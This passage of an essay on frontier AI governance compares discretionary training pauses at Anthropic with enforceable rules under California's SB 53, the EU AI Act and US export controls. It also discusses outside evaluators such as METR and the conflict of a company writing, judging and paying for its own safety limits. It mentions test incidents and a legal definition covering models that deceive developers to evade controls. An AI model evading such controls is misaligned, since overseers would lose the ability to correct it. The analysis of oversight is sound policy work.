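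On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify these practices. If OpenAI finishes it, a written condition could trigger a future pause.

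Anthropic's training delay was discretionary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision. The company therefore raised the standard and delayed training at the same time. Its policy allows it to pause whenever it sees fit, but nothing in Amodei's reasons suggests that the policy required this pause.

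Amodei also announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved. A pause with a condition for ending it is better than an open-ended promise, but the company decides when the filters are good enough. A third measure, which is easier to check, is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. An auditor with the right logs could find a violation by comparing two dates.

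A discretionary pause can protect people as well as a required one, but nobody outside the company can predict it or object if it doesn't happen. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

Whether Anthropic's six-week delay is substantial is also disputed. Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Forecasters at Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both views can be right, because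 a delay that sets one company back considerably may hardly affect when the first dangerous model appears.

### Enforcement from outside

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some legal weight to companies' own safety rules. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

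The law leaves the company in charge of the limit, because a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A finite penalty can work as a price for breaking the rule, as Besanson's calculation showed for trained agents. The attorney general could bring several violations at once, and bad publicity may cost more than the fine, but neither is certain.

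The Anthropic test incidents probably did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

It can also be unclear which document the law makes binding. Anthropic states in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. That document overlaps with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce a promise made in a developer's better-known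 document.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on ownership. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. This covers several of the tests of ownership discussed earlier, though a company can still assign some of the roles to a committee. The Code also sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and the test incidents would fit that description more easily than they fit California's.

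Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers include stopping a system, but they are only four months old. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research may fall outside it.

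On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). A June executive order had called for voluntary government access before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal shows that a government can act quickly with a general power it already has, though outside enforcement can be as discretionary as a chief executive's decision. It is poor evidence for enforceable rules, because a developer can't check in advance whether it is within an unpublished limit.

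METR's role at Anthropic is to gather evidence. It can publish what it finds but cannot stop a test or a release. Their agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. This helped even before METR began investigating, because Anthropic found the January incident while preparing the records. The agreement runs for eight weeks and either side can decline to extend it, although Anthropic says METR will have as much time as it thinks necessary.

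Amodei wants to make this kind of access permanent by having outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with some, and Amodei proposes making them a legal requirement. They could notice a failed assumption much sooner than an investigator who arrives after the harm. Their independence would depend on who pays them and who can end their access.

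### The company as author, judge and payer

The best argument for letting developers set their own limits is that they know the most and can act fastest. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search, and had a new blocking classifier running within weeks. A legislature could hardly have written a rule about isolated tests in that time, and it would have needed the company's help to understand what had gone wrong. Developers' own rules can also serve as drafts for laws. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

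Amodei adds that competition can improve these rules through a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy responsible practices because recruits and customers favour them. The July disclosures offer some support, since OpenAI's openness about its breach led Anthropic to look for breaches of its own. They also show the limits of this process, because the incidents Anthropic found had gone unnoticed until then.

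The argument that these rules don't meet the conditions is that the same company writes the limit, judges whether it has met it and pays for keeping it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. OpenAI accepted that increase soon after a public breach. It would be harder to accept in a year without a breach and with a competitor a few weeks ahead, and harder still if the rule required the company to abandon a finished model. Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause before the rule was tested, and gave this kind of pressure as its reason.

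Separating the three roles would keep much of the advantage in speed and knowledge. The company could still write the detailed rules and run the monitors, but a chief executive who wanted to release a model would have to persuade someone who gains nothing from the release that the company had met those rules. Anthropic's own policy favours a similar separation across the industry, in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate.
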